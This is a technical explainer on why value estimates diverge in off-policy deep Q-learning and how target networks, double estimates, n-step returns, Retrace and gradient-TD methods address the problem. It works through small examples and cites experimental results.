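The first term is the share of updates that correct the estimate of $s$, and the sum after it is the share that use this estimate in their targets. If the data come from following the target policy for a long time, the agent leaves each state as often as it arrives, so the two shares are equal and the column sum is $(1-\gamma)d(s)$, which is always positive. In the version with two actions, $s_2$ receives half the updates, but all of them use its estimate in their targets, so its column sum is $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$.

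A negative column sum removes the guarantee of convergence, but $w$ can still converge. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 30 transitions from $s_2$ for each one from $s_1$, the column sum for $s_2$ is slightly negative, but $w$ converges because 30 is above the threshold of 24.5.

The argument covers a fixed target policy and a linear approximator. Q-learning's target policy changes whenever a weight update changes which action has the highest value, so even ε-greedy data from the current network don't exactly meet the condition. Francisco Melo and colleagues proved in 2008 that Q-learning with linear features converges under conditions that essentially require the algorithm to behave as if it were on-policy.

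### Baird's counterexample

Value estimates can also diverge with a larger approximator than the one in the two-state example, as Leemon Baird showed in 1995. His counterexample has seven states and eight weights. Six "upper" states have the estimates $2w_i + w_8$, for $i$ from 1 to 6, and the seventh has the estimate $w_7 + 2w_8$. Every reward is 0 and $\gamma = 0.99$. One action moves the agent to a random upper state and the other moves it to the seventh state. The behaviour policy takes the first action with probability 6/7, which spreads the data evenly over all seven states. The target policy always moves to the seventh state.

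An update at an upper state raises its estimate towards the seventh state's, partly by increasing $w_8$. The seventh state's estimate counts $w_8$ twice, so the target rises too. The upper states get six updates for each update at the seventh state, where the correction is only 1% of the state's value. The seventh state's column sum is $1/7 - 0.99$, or about $-0.85$.

The weights diverge for any positive step size, even when each update uses exact averages over all seven states, so sampling noise isn't the cause. The growth can be so slow that a short experiment could easily miss it. With exact averages and a step size of 0.01, the unstable combination of weights grows by about 0.24% per sweep over the states, or 11-fold in 1,000 sweeps.

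Eight weights with these features can represent any list of seven values, so the approximator is as expressive as a table. If the learner computed a target for every state and fitted them all exactly before computing new ones, it would reproduce the tabular method and converge. It diverges because it takes partial steps with shared weights.

The two-state example, by contrast, can diverge even with complete fitting. With equal numbers of both transitions, fitting the targets as well as possible multiplies $w$ by $1.2\gamma$ per round, or 1.188 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A larger network or more thorough fitting may therefore help, but neither is enough in general.

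### What each repair removes

Each member of the deadly triad corresponds to a repair that stops the growth in the two-state example. Several other changes that sound like repairs leave all three members in place:

| Change | What it removes | Effect on the two-state example at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate table entry for each state | Function approximation | Training on $s_1$ moves its estimate to 0.99 times that of $s_2$, where it stops |
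| Complete observed returns as targets | Bootstrapping | Every target is 0, so every small step shrinks $w$ |
| Updates in on-policy proportions | Off-policy learning | $w$ shrinks, by about a quarter per 100 updates at a ratio of 99 to 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$ |
| Smaller steps | Nothing | $w$ grows more slowly |
| Complete fitting before each new target | Nothing | $w$ grows by 18.8% per round with equal data |

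Each of the three real fixes has a serious drawback. Tables don't scale to large state spaces, training only on on-policy data rules out replay, and learning from complete returns means waiting for the outcome and accepting all its noise.

One intermediate option, which Geoffrey Gordon proposed in 1995, is to use only approximators that average stored targets, as nearest-neighbour methods do. An average can't exceed its largest input, so an estimate can't overshoot its targets. Sutton and colleagues object that this seems to require storing many of the training examples, which defeats the purpose of a compact approximator. Another proposal, from 2001, keeps the off-policy data but reweights every state to match the target policy's proportions. The weight is the product of all the importance-sampling ratios since the start of the data, and this product varies so much that the researchers who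 proposed it later abandoned the approach.

### From linear features to neural networks

A network has no fixed features. The effect of one update on other estimates depends on the current weights and changes during training. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, approximate the effect of one small gradient step on all the Q-values at once:

$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \alpha K D\,(\mathcal{T}^*Q - Q)$$

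Here $\mathcal{T}^*Q$ is the list of Bellman targets and $D$ again holds the share of data for each state-action pair. The entry $K_{ij}$ measures how far a step at pair $j$ moves the estimate at pair $i$. It is the inner product of the gradients of the two estimates, and researchers call the whole matrix the neural tangent kernel. For a table, $K$ is 0 off the diagonal. In the two-state example it is

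$$K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

so a step at $s_1$ moves the estimate at $s_2$ twice as far as the estimate at $s_1$ itself.

Achiam and colleagues then ask when this update is a contraction, meaning that it always reduces the largest difference between two sets of Q-values. For a constant $K$, they prove that two conditions on every pair $i$ are enough:

$$\alpha K_{ii}\, d_i < 1, \qquad (1+\gamma)\sum_{j \neq i} |K_{ij}|\, d_j \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\, K_{ii}\, d_i$$

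The condition on the left stops a step from overshooting its own target. The condition on the right limits how much updates at all other pairs can change the value estimate of pair $i$, relative to the update at pair $i$ itself. At $\gamma = 0.99$, their combined effect can be at most 1/199 of the effect of pair $i$'s own update.

Achiam and colleagues call the second condition extremely restrictive, and no dataset can meet it in the two-state example. $s_1$ would need 398 times as much data as $s_2$, while $s_2$ would need 99.5 times as much as $s_1$. Yet learning is stable whenever $s_2$ has more than 24.5 times as much data as $s_1$. The conditions therefore help identify what pushes learning towards divergence, but a run that fails them won't necessarily diverge. They also leave out target networks, and in a real network $K$ changes at every step.

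Achiam and colleagues also list failures caused by the data and the step size. Value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data change only through generalisation, and bootstrapping then spreads their errors to other pairs. If the steps are too large, the linear approximation is no longer accurate.

They also measured $K$ in newly initialised networks, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robot tasks. Deeper networks had more spillover between pairs. Networks with ReLU units, which output either 0 or their input, commonly had the most. Networks with sine units had large diagonal entries in $K$ and little spillover.

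Their algorithm, PreQN, is designed to cancel the spillover. For each batch it computes $K$ and adjusts the TD errors so that each estimate moves towards its own target. It then shrinks the step until the actual changes line up closely with the intended ones. In five simulated robot tasks, PreQN was stable without a target network, a second critic or an adaptive optimiser. It did better than TD3 and SAC on some tasks, such as Ant, and worse on others, such as Hopper. It was more than 50% slower than their SAC implementation.

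PreQN still diverged occasionally with ReLU units until Achiam and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which somewhat reduced performance. One likely reason for the divergence is that the correction covers only the pairs in the batch, not the next states that supply their targets. Their results also suggest that reducing spillover doesn't by itself ensure good performance. TD3 with sine units moved its estimates more directly towards their targets than TD3 with ReLU units, but generally performed worse, although they hadn't retuned it for sine units.

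Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, split the instability into a part that comes from the data and a part that comes from the network's curvature. Write $x$ for a state-action pair in the data, $x'$ for the next pair under the target policy, and $v$ for any direction in which the weights could change. The off-policy condition is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,(v^\top \nabla Q(x'))\,(v^\top \nabla Q(x))\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top \nabla Q(x))^2\big] < 0$$

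It requires that a change in the weights moves the current estimates by more than it moves the discounted next estimates in the same direction. In the two-state example with data only from $s_1$, the left side is $2\gamma - 1$ for $v = 1$, which is exactly the growth rate of $w$ before the step size. The nonlinear condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(r + \gamma Q(x') - Q(x))\; v^\top \nabla^2 Q(x)\, v\,\big] < 0$$

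Here the TD error multiplies the network's curvature, $\nabla^2 Q$, which measures how the gradient changes as the weights move. A linear approximator has no curvature, so the term is 0 and only the off-policy condition matters. In a network the term can be positive or negative, and its size grows with the TD errors.

The stability criterion requires the sum of the two left-hand sides to be negative in every direction, so a strongly negative term can offset a positive one. With on-policy data, the off-policy condition holds for networks as well, because $x$ and $x'$ have the same distribution and the factor $\gamma$ makes the first part smaller than the second. On-policy data does not guarantee that the nonlinear term is negative, which fits Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's earlier example of a nonlinear approximator that diverges even on-policy. Gallici and colleagues also prove that suitable normalisation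 can satisfy the criterion with off-policy data.

Divergence is possible under these conditions, but in practice, runaway growth is less common than one might expect from the theory.

### Updates with a convergence guarantee

All the updates above treat the target as a fixed number, even though it depends on the weights. They are therefore "semi-gradient" updates. They don't follow the gradient of any fixed loss, so they aren't guaranteed to reduce one.

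Residual-gradient methods, which Baird proposed alongside his counterexample, differentiate the target as well as the estimate. When the two-state learner trains on $s_1$, the squared TD error is $(2\gamma - 1)^2w^2$, and a gradient step changes $w$ by $-\alpha(2\gamma - 1)^2 w$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this lowers $w$ by 9.6%, whereas the semi-gradient update raises it by 9.8%. With suitable step sizes, the method converges to a minimum of the mean squared Bellman error, which is the average squared gap between the estimates and their expected targets. This holds for off-policy data and for neural networks, though a network may reach only a local minimum.

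The residual-gradient method is usually slow. When training on $s_2$, the semi-gradient update reduces $w$ by 0.4%, whereas the residual-gradient update reduces it by only 0.004%, because it multiplies the already small TD error by another small factor.

It also needs two independent samples of the next state to get an unbiased gradient. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Without discounting, the true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With one sample per step, the method settles on 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, because these smoother but incorrect estimates lower the average squared TD error from 1/8 to 1/16. The problem does not arise if a simulator can return to A and draw another next state, or if the environment has no randomness.

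**Gradient-TD methods**, which date from 2009, avoid the second sample by learning a second function, $h(s)$, that estimates the expected TD error in each state. They minimise the projected Bellman error, which is roughly the part of the Bellman error that the approximator can do something about. In the variant TDC (TD with gradient correction), the update is

$$\Delta w = \alpha\big[\,\delta\,\nabla \hat v(s) - \gamma\, h(s)\,\nabla \hat v(s')\,\big]$$

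where $\delta$ is the TD error and $\hat v$ the value estimate. The first term is the ordinary update, and the second corrects for its effect on the next state. If the two-state learner trains only on $s_1$, then $h$ approaches $(2\gamma-1)w$ and the total becomes $-\alpha(2\gamma-1)^2w$, so $w$ shrinks. Until $h$ has caught up, however, $w$ still grows. For linear approximators with off-policy data, these methods converge to the same solution that ordinary TD would reach if it were stable, given suitable step sizes. The price is a second set of weights with its own step size, which needs tuning for each problem.

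**Emphatic TD**, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2015, keeps the ordinary update and changes how much each step counts. It multiplies the update at step $t$ by

$$F_t = \gamma\,\rho_{t-1}F_{t-1} + 1, \qquad F_0 = 1$$

where $\rho$ is the importance-sampling ratio. This gives more weight to states that the target policy would visit often if it took over from the behaviour policy. In their two-action example at $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights on $s_1$ and $s_2$ change from 0.5 each to 0.5 and 9.5, and $A$ changes from $-0.2$ to 3.4. Sutton and colleagues prove that this makes the average linear update stable for any target policy whose actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes, with one set of weights and one step size.

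Emphatic TD's average update is stable, but its individual updates are noisy. In the same example, $F$ returns to 1 after every leftward move, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ ten rightward moves in a row bring it to about 1,870. This happens about once in a thousand tries, and the resulting update counts nearly two thousand times as much as one made when $F$ is 1. The average of $F^2$ grows without limit, because each step multiplies it by about 1.96. Like other reweighting methods, emphatic TD also needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

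Deep reinforcement learning has rarely used these methods. Semi-gradient updates are simpler and usually faster, and tricks such as target networks made them stable enough for many tasks. The gradient-TD guarantees also mostly covered linear approximators, and the first extension to neural networks needed second derivatives. Andrew Patterson and colleagues removed that need in 2022, but only for one-step targets, which pass reward information back slowly.

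*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to targets that combine many steps. Its two algorithms use a variant of TDC that also keeps $h$ small. Gradient PPO replaces the value-learning part of PPO. Over 30 runs per task, it clearly beat PPO on two of four simulated robot tasks and matched it on the other two, with no loss of speed. QRC(λ) is a form of Q-learning that learns from each transition once, without a replay buffer. It beat StreamQ, a recent streaming algorithm, on all five games of MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games.

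These results show that gradient-TD methods can work well with neural networks, but are weak evidence about off-policy divergence. Gradient PPO learns from on-policy data and QRC(λ) does not store old transitions, so neither was tested where the mismatch between data and target policy is greatest. Elelimy and colleagues also tuned their algorithms on these tasks but ran PPO and StreamQ with standard settings.

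In 2025 nobody had proved that TDC converges with a nonlinear approximator. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) derives exact gradients for TDC with a neural network and analyses its convergence. This analysis covers the evaluation of a fixed policy, but Q-learning's target policy changes as it learns. *R-GTD* (2026) studies gradient-TD in singular regimes, where a key matrix that is usually assumed to have an inverse does not have one.

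## Choosing the training target: target networks, double estimates and n-step returns

Most deep Q-learning systems keep the semi-gradient update but change its target. Starting from the standard target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, designers can change which copy of the network supplies the value, how the next action is chosen, and how many observed rewards are added before the estimate. Each change takes a few lines of code and can determine whether value estimates stay near the true values or grow past a million.

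### Target networks

DQN overwrites its target network, the frozen copy that supplies the targets, with the current weights every 10,000 steps. Actor-critic methods usually blend instead, moving the copy a small fraction $\tau$ of the way at a time:

$$\theta^- \leftarrow \tau\,\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta^-$$

With TD3's setting of $\tau = 0.005$, the copy takes about 200 such moves to absorb 63% of a change in the Q-network.

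With a frozen copy, raising an estimate no longer raises its target immediately, but the target still rises at the next copy. If the learner in the two-state example trains only on $s_1$ (at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$), 100 updates multiply the weight by 11,500 without a target network, and by 1.98 with one that refreshes every 100 updates. The weight then nearly doubles with each further copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) also reports that periodic copying slows the divergence in this example but doesn't stop it.

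A target network slows learning. While it is frozen, the online network can learn only one Bellman backup, so the value of a reward spreads back about one time step per target update, or somewhat faster where the network generalises well. If the target network is updated every 10,000 training steps, a reward 100 time steps away takes about a million training steps to affect the estimated value of the decision that led to it.

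Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, looked at when the copy matters. They trained critics for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with $\tau$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, where 1 means no target network. With a fixed policy, all three settings converged to similar values, although the estimates were more volatile at $\tau = 1$. When the actor was learning from the critic at the same time, the fast-moving copies led to wild divergence. This points to the interaction between policy and critic as the main danger: the actor moves towards whatever the critic overrates, and the critic then bootstraps from those same actions. TD3 updates its actor only once for every two critic updates for this reason. (Some normalised networks can do without the copy.)

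### Why the maximum is too high

Even a perfectly frozen target has an upward bias if it takes a maximum over imperfect estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger of the two averages $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. The update passes this error to the previous state, whose own maximum adds another 0.56, and so on. If it enters every backup, the total at $\gamma = 0.99$ is

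$$0.56 \times (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = 0.56 \times 99 \approx 56$$

This calculation is pessimistic because training averages away some of the noise. The bias is also proportional to the size of the errors, so errors a tenth as large would give a total bias of 5.6. But the bias grows with the number of actions. With all 18 joystick actions, the mean maximum is 1.82 and the total is about 180, well above the largest return possible with clipped rewards.

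Overestimation can occur without random noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of $C > 0$, the largest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With two actions and errors of $+1$ and $-1$, the maximum is exactly 1 too high. They also fitted polynomials to noise-free samples of the true values of ten equally good actions. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. The most flexible polynomials passed through every sample but overestimated more between the samples, so a bigger network doesn't necessarily reduce overestimation.

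Overestimation does no harm if it raises every action's value equally, because the ranking of actions stays the same. DQN played *Pong* optimally while overestimating slightly. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, its scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. The bias is also a poor substitute for an exploration bonus, because it comes from the updates and can make the agent confident in a bad action.

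### Double and clipped double estimates

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two estimators. One picks the best-looking next action and the other supplies its value. If their errors are independent, the second has no reason to overrate the action that the first happened to overrate. Double DQN gets a cheap second estimator by using the target network:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\,\theta^-\big)$$

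Double estimates can be too low when the actions differ in value. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same unit-normal errors, the first estimator picks the worse one 24% of the time. The double estimate therefore averages 0.76, below the true maximum of 1, while the plain maximum averages 1.20.

Clipped double Q-learning, the version in TD3, goes further and takes the lower of two critics' values for the actor's chosen action:

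$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q\big(s', \mu_{\phi^-}(s');\,\theta_i^-\big)$$

If one estimator chooses between the two equally good actions and the errors of both estimators are independent, the three rules compare as follows:

| Target | Value given to the next state | Mean error per backup | Total if it enters every backup ($\gamma = 0.99$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | The largest estimate | +0.56 | +56 |
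| Double | The second estimator's value for the first one's choice | 0 | 0 |
| Clipped double | The lower of both estimators' values for that choice | −0.28 | −28 |

Fujimoto and colleagues take the minimum of two critics' estimates and accept the resulting negative bias. An actor avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates tend not to spread through the policy the way overestimates do. The minimum also favours states where the two critics agree. They chose it after trying milder corrections for overestimation. The Double DQN rule didn't help much because an actor changes slowly, which left the current and target critics too similar. Using two separate actor-critic pairs reduced the overestimation but didn't remove it.

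Removing the minimum from TD3 cut the average return on the simulated Ant robot from 4,185 to 850, and on Walker2d from 4,565 to 2,579. On HalfCheetah, the return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, and the Double DQN rule scored highest, at 10,307. The useful amount of pessimism therefore depends on the task.

Double DQN also had mixed results on individual Atari games, although it was better than DQN overall. With DQN's own hyperparameters, it raised the median human-normalised score over 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%. The *Asterix* score rose from about 6,000 to 15,150, while the *Centipede* score fell from about 8,300 to 4,100. Immediately after the online network is copied to the target network, the two are identical, so Double DQN briefly reverts to plain Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the time between copies in their tuned version partly to reduce this effect.

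Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in every one of 57 games except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where their agents earned no reward. Their method, *Deep Double Q-learning*, trains two Q-functions on separate batches. The two share all layers but the last. In each function's training target, that function chooses the action and the other estimates its value. Compared with Double DQN, this reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved learning in 47 and raised the aggregate score by 31%, but ran 11% slower.

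Making the two Q-functions more independent lowered the estimates further but did not keep improving the scores. With fully separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Also giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and substantially hurt performance. So the network with the most accurate estimates on average did not always play best.

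### Bootstrapping later: n-step returns

An n-step return adds up several observed rewards before using an estimate:

$$y = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_n, a')$$

With $n = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate is multiplied by 0.904 instead of 0.99. The 0.56 error from the two-action case enters only once every ten steps, so the total error falls from 56 to about 5.3. Rewards also travel back ten steps per backup, which offsets the delay from a target network. In the two-state example with equal data from both states, the weight stops growing once $n$ reaches 19.

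The ten-step target is noisier, because it includes the randomness of ten rewards and transitions. It also has a bias that appears only with off-policy data. The first action belongs to the state-action pair being updated, but the next $n-1$ actions come from the behaviour policy. In the corridor from the introduction, $\gamma = 0.9$ and moving down from $s_2$ is worth 0.9. Suppose the agent moves down to $s_3$ and then, while exploring, moves back up to $s_2$. The one-step target is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, which is correct. The two-step target is $0.9^2 \times 0.9 = 0.73$, which undervalues the good first move because the second was bad. If the behaviour policy moves up from $s_3$ half the time, the average two-step target is 0.81.

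Importance sampling removes this bias by weighting the return by the product of the ratios $\pi(a|s)/\mu(a|s)$ at each step, where $\pi$ is the target policy and $\mu$ the behaviour policy. This product is very noisy. If the target policy is greedy and the behaviour policy picks between two actions with equal probability, the product over ten steps is 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and 0 otherwise.

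Retrace, which Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, caps each ratio at 1. It adds up the TD errors along the recorded path:

$$\Delta Q(s_0,a_0) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_t)\, \delta_t, \qquad c_i = \lambda \min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\mu(a_i|s_i)}\right)$$

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

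Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later errors lose weight. Each TD error uses the target policy's action at the next state, and the coefficients $c_i$ determine how much the errors further along the path count. In the corridor with $\lambda = 1$ and a greedy target policy, the target policy has probability 0 of moving up from $s_3$. If the agent moves up, the coefficient is therefore 0 and the sum stops there, which leaves the correct one-step update. If the agent moves down, the coefficient is 1. Suppose the estimate for moving down from $s_3$ is still 0.5. The one-step target would be 0.45, but Retrace adds the discounted next TD error, $0.9 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.45$, and reaches 0.9 in a single update.

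Older corrections handled only part of this problem:

| Method | Coefficient $c_i$ | Variance | Converges for | Uses long returns when the policies are similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling | $\pi/\mu$ | High | Any two policies | Yes |
| $Q^\pi(\lambda)$ | $\lambda$ | Low | Similar policies only | Yes |
| Tree-backup | $\lambda\pi$ | Low | Any two policies | No |
| Retrace | $\lambda\min(1,\pi/\mu)$ | Low | Any two policies | Yes |

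Tree-backup loses information even on-policy. If the target and behaviour policies both choose between two actions with equal probability, its weight after ten steps is about 0.001 at $\lambda = 1$, whereas Retrace's is still 1.

Munos and colleagues proved that, for a table and a fixed target policy, Retrace's expected update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, whatever the behaviour policy. If the target policy becomes greedier over time, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ even if the behaviour policy doesn't become greedy. Their analysis of the expected updates assumes sufficiently pessimistic starting values. The result also showed that Watkins' multi-step method, Q(λ), converges, which had been an open question since 1989. These proofs don't cover neural networks, so Retrace doesn't remove the deadly triad.

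Like other reweighting methods, Retrace needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, so it can't be used with most human play data. With a greedy target policy, every non-greedy action cuts the sum short, so on old or very exploratory data Retrace bootstraps almost as early as one-step Q-learning. Badia and colleagues used a version of Retrace in Agent57. Many other agents, including Rainbow, use uncorrected n-step returns despite the bias.

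### How often the estimates diverge

Van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) tested how these choices affect stability. They combined four targets, three return lengths (1, 3 and 10 steps), four network sizes and seven replay settings, which gave 336 combinations. They ran each combination three times on each of 57 Atari games, around 57,000 runs in total. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length for DQN.

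The replay settings differed in their use of prioritised replay, which draws a transition with probability proportional to $|\delta|^{\alpha}$, where $\delta$ is its last recorded TD error. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives uniform sampling. Larger values replay badly predicted transitions more often and make the data more off-policy. In the two-state example, the TD error at $s_1$ is 49 times that at $s_2$, so prioritised replay with $\alpha = 1$ would draw $s_1$ 49 times as often, while stability requires 24.5 times as much data from $s_2$ as from $s_1$. An importance-sampling correction multiplies each update by $1/(Np)^{\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of stored transitions and $p$ is the probability of drawing this one. At $\beta = 1$ it cancels the effect of non-uniform sampling on average. The study used either $\beta = 0.4$, which cancels only part of the effect, or no correction.

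The four targets differ in which network picks the next action and which one values it. Soft divergence here means that some estimate went beyond ±100, the limit that clipped rewards allow at $\gamma = 0.99$:

| Target | Picks the action | Values the action | Runs with soft divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target network | Current network | 33% |
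| Target Q-learning (as in DQN) | Target network | Target network | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | Current network | Target network | About 10% |

Separating the choice from the valuation helped even when the value came from the network in training, and using a frozen network for the value helped more. The other settings mattered as much as the target did:

| Change | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
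| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% to 21% | Also fell |
| From smaller to larger networks | 53% to 67% | Steady at about 10% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

The effect of network size contradicted the study's hypothesis that a more flexible network would behave more like a table, though larger networks still achieved better scores. Leaving out the importance-sampling correction raised the share of diverging runs by up to 10 percentage points.

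No run became unbounded, meaning that none produced a number the computer could not represent. This is a lenient test, because 32-bit numbers go up to about $10^{38}$. Many estimates passed a million and then typically fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way if the learner also trains a second parameter $u$, so that the estimates are $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. The values first grow and then converge to 0. A network that can change its features can therefore sometimes recover when estimates based on fixed features would keep growing.

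Runs with soft divergence generally scored worse, although some with value estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the ranking of actions was preserved. The best of the 336 settings used plain Q-learning, ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. Plain Q-learning was the target that diverged most often, but here the long returns reduced the bootstrapping. This is a single result, the best of many after short training, and it is better evidence for ten-step returns than against double estimates.

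### How much old data to keep

A larger replay buffer holds more varied experience, but unless the agent collects data faster, it also holds older experience. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, separated these effects by changing the update-to-data ratio, the number of gradient steps per environment step. DQN's standard ratio is 0.25. With a buffer of one million transitions, the oldest data are then 250,000 gradient updates old. They varied both quantities for Rainbow on 14 Atari games, with three runs per game. The table gives the median change from the standard setting:

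| Age of the oldest data (gradient updates) | Buffer of 1 million | Buffer of 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 million | −77% | −55% |
| 2.5 million | −57% | +29% |
| 250,000 | 0 (standard) | +18% |
| 25,000 | +17% | Not run |

Every run had the same number of gradient updates, so getting fresher data took more environment steps. The 17% gain in the bottom row took ten times as many. The 29% gain from the larger buffer took no extra steps, only more memory, because the ratio stayed at 0.25. Fresher data usually helped, but with a buffer of 10 million transitions it reduced the gain from 29% to 18%. The drop came from *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where agents trained only on data from recent policies seemed unable to find the rare rewards.

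Plain DQN improved by only 0.1% with the same tenfold increase in buffer size. Fedus and colleagues then added Rainbow's components to DQN, and removed them from Rainbow, one at a time. Only n-step returns determined whether a larger buffer helped. DQN benefited from a larger buffer when it used three-step returns, and Rainbow no longer benefited when they were removed. Prioritised replay had little effect, although selecting useful transitions might seem more important in a larger buffer.

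This is surprising, because uncorrected n-step returns should suffer most from old data. The smaller weight on the bootstrapped estimate doesn't explain it, since one-step DQN with its discount reduced to match that weight still gained nothing from a larger buffer. Noise explains some of it. A large buffer averages over more varied data, which should matter more for noisy targets, and the gains did shrink when Fedus and colleagues turned off "sticky actions", a setting that randomly repeats the agent's last action. But some gains remained, so most of the effect lacks a tested explanation. Longer returns also helped agents that trained only on an earlier DQN's 200 million recorded frames, none of which came from the agents' own policies. At least on Atari, these experiments are a better guide to choosing $n$ than the theory.

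### A loop that starts with a reward

The maximum can also go wrong without any estimation noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a loop that starts when the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and receives a positive reward:

1. The update raises $Q(s,a)$.
2. The next state $s'$ looks much like $s$, and the network has a separate output for each action, so $Q(s',a)$ rises too, more than the values of the other actions.
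3. The maximum at $s'$ now tends to select $a$ again, and the target becomes $r + \gamma Q(s',a)$.
4. The higher target raises $Q(s,a)$ further, and the loop repeats.

If the algorithm keeps replaying this one transition and $Q(s',a)$ stays equal to $Q(s,a)$, the estimate converges to $r/(1-\gamma)$, the value of collecting the same reward at every step forever. For a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100. A double estimate wouldn't necessarily help, because both networks can generalise in the same way.

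As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the best next action matched the action just taken in *Alien*, and found far more matches than an even spread over 18 actions would give. This is weak support, since repeating an action is often correct, such as when moving down a corridor. Their remedy tests the idea more directly by forbidding the target from choosing the same action again when a transition has a positive reward. The rule clearly improved scores in *Alien*, where rewards are frequent, but made little difference in *Amidar*, *BankHeist* and *Breakout*, and sometimes scores were better without it. It also makes the target wrong whenever repeating the action is best. The rule is worth trying on a task with dense rewards and suspiciously high values, but the evidence doesn't support it as a default.

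### Checking a run for divergence

Anyone training a Q-function can detect most of these problems with a few logged numbers:

1. **Work out the possible range.** Hoppe and Toussaint (2020), in *QGRAPH-Bounded Q-Learning*, derive it from the smallest and largest possible rewards. The top of the range is the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, or the largest reward itself if that is higher. The bottom is the smallest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, or the smallest reward itself if that is lower. The undivided rewards matter because an episode can end after a single step.
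2. **Log the largest $|Q|$** throughout training, along with the signed minimum and maximum, and compare them with this range. Use the rewards that the learner trains on, after any clipping or bonuses.
3. **Compare predictions with observed returns** at regular intervals, using the current policy with almost no exploration.
4. **Plot the score alongside the values.** Rising values with a falling score were the pattern in *Asterix*.

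The signs matter in the second step. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 0, the range at $\gamma = 0.99$ is −100 to 0, so an estimate of +3 is wrong even though it is small. The range is also much wider than the values a real policy can reach. An agent that scores one point every 20 steps has a true value of at most about 5.5, so an estimate of 60 would pass the check despite being more than ten times too high. The loop that Chen and colleagues describe would also pass, because its limit is exactly the upper bound.

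The third step catches these cases. Nagarajan and colleagues pause training every 250,000 steps and run the agent for 125,000 steps, taking a random action only once in a thousand steps. For each state-action pair in the completed episodes, they record the network's prediction and the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, clipped as in training. The overestimation is the average prediction minus the average return. If a time limit cuts an episode short, they add the network's discounted estimate for the last state to the return. This has little effect in a long episode, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the estimate has a weight below 0.005 for all but about the last 530 steps. In short episodes the estimate can dominate the result, and the check then partly compares the network's predictions with its own estimates.

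When an estimate leaves the range, the ends of episodes are worth checking. Hoppe and Toussaint trained small critics on every combination of four transitions between three states, with ten random starts each. Estimates were almost perfect for transitions into a terminal state, whose targets are just the reward. They varied far more between runs when the data contained no path to a terminal state, and most of all when the path looped forever. Episodes that stop at a time limit often leave transitions with no path to a terminal state in the buffer.

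A single check of the value estimates late in training can miss a problem or misjudge it. Sabatelli, Louppe and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating two value functions instead of one*, compared DQN's estimates during training with the returns of the trained agent. In *Pong* the estimates rose sharply early on and then fell back towards the observed returns, while in *Enduro* they kept rising until training ended.

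## Normalised networks and heavier data reuse

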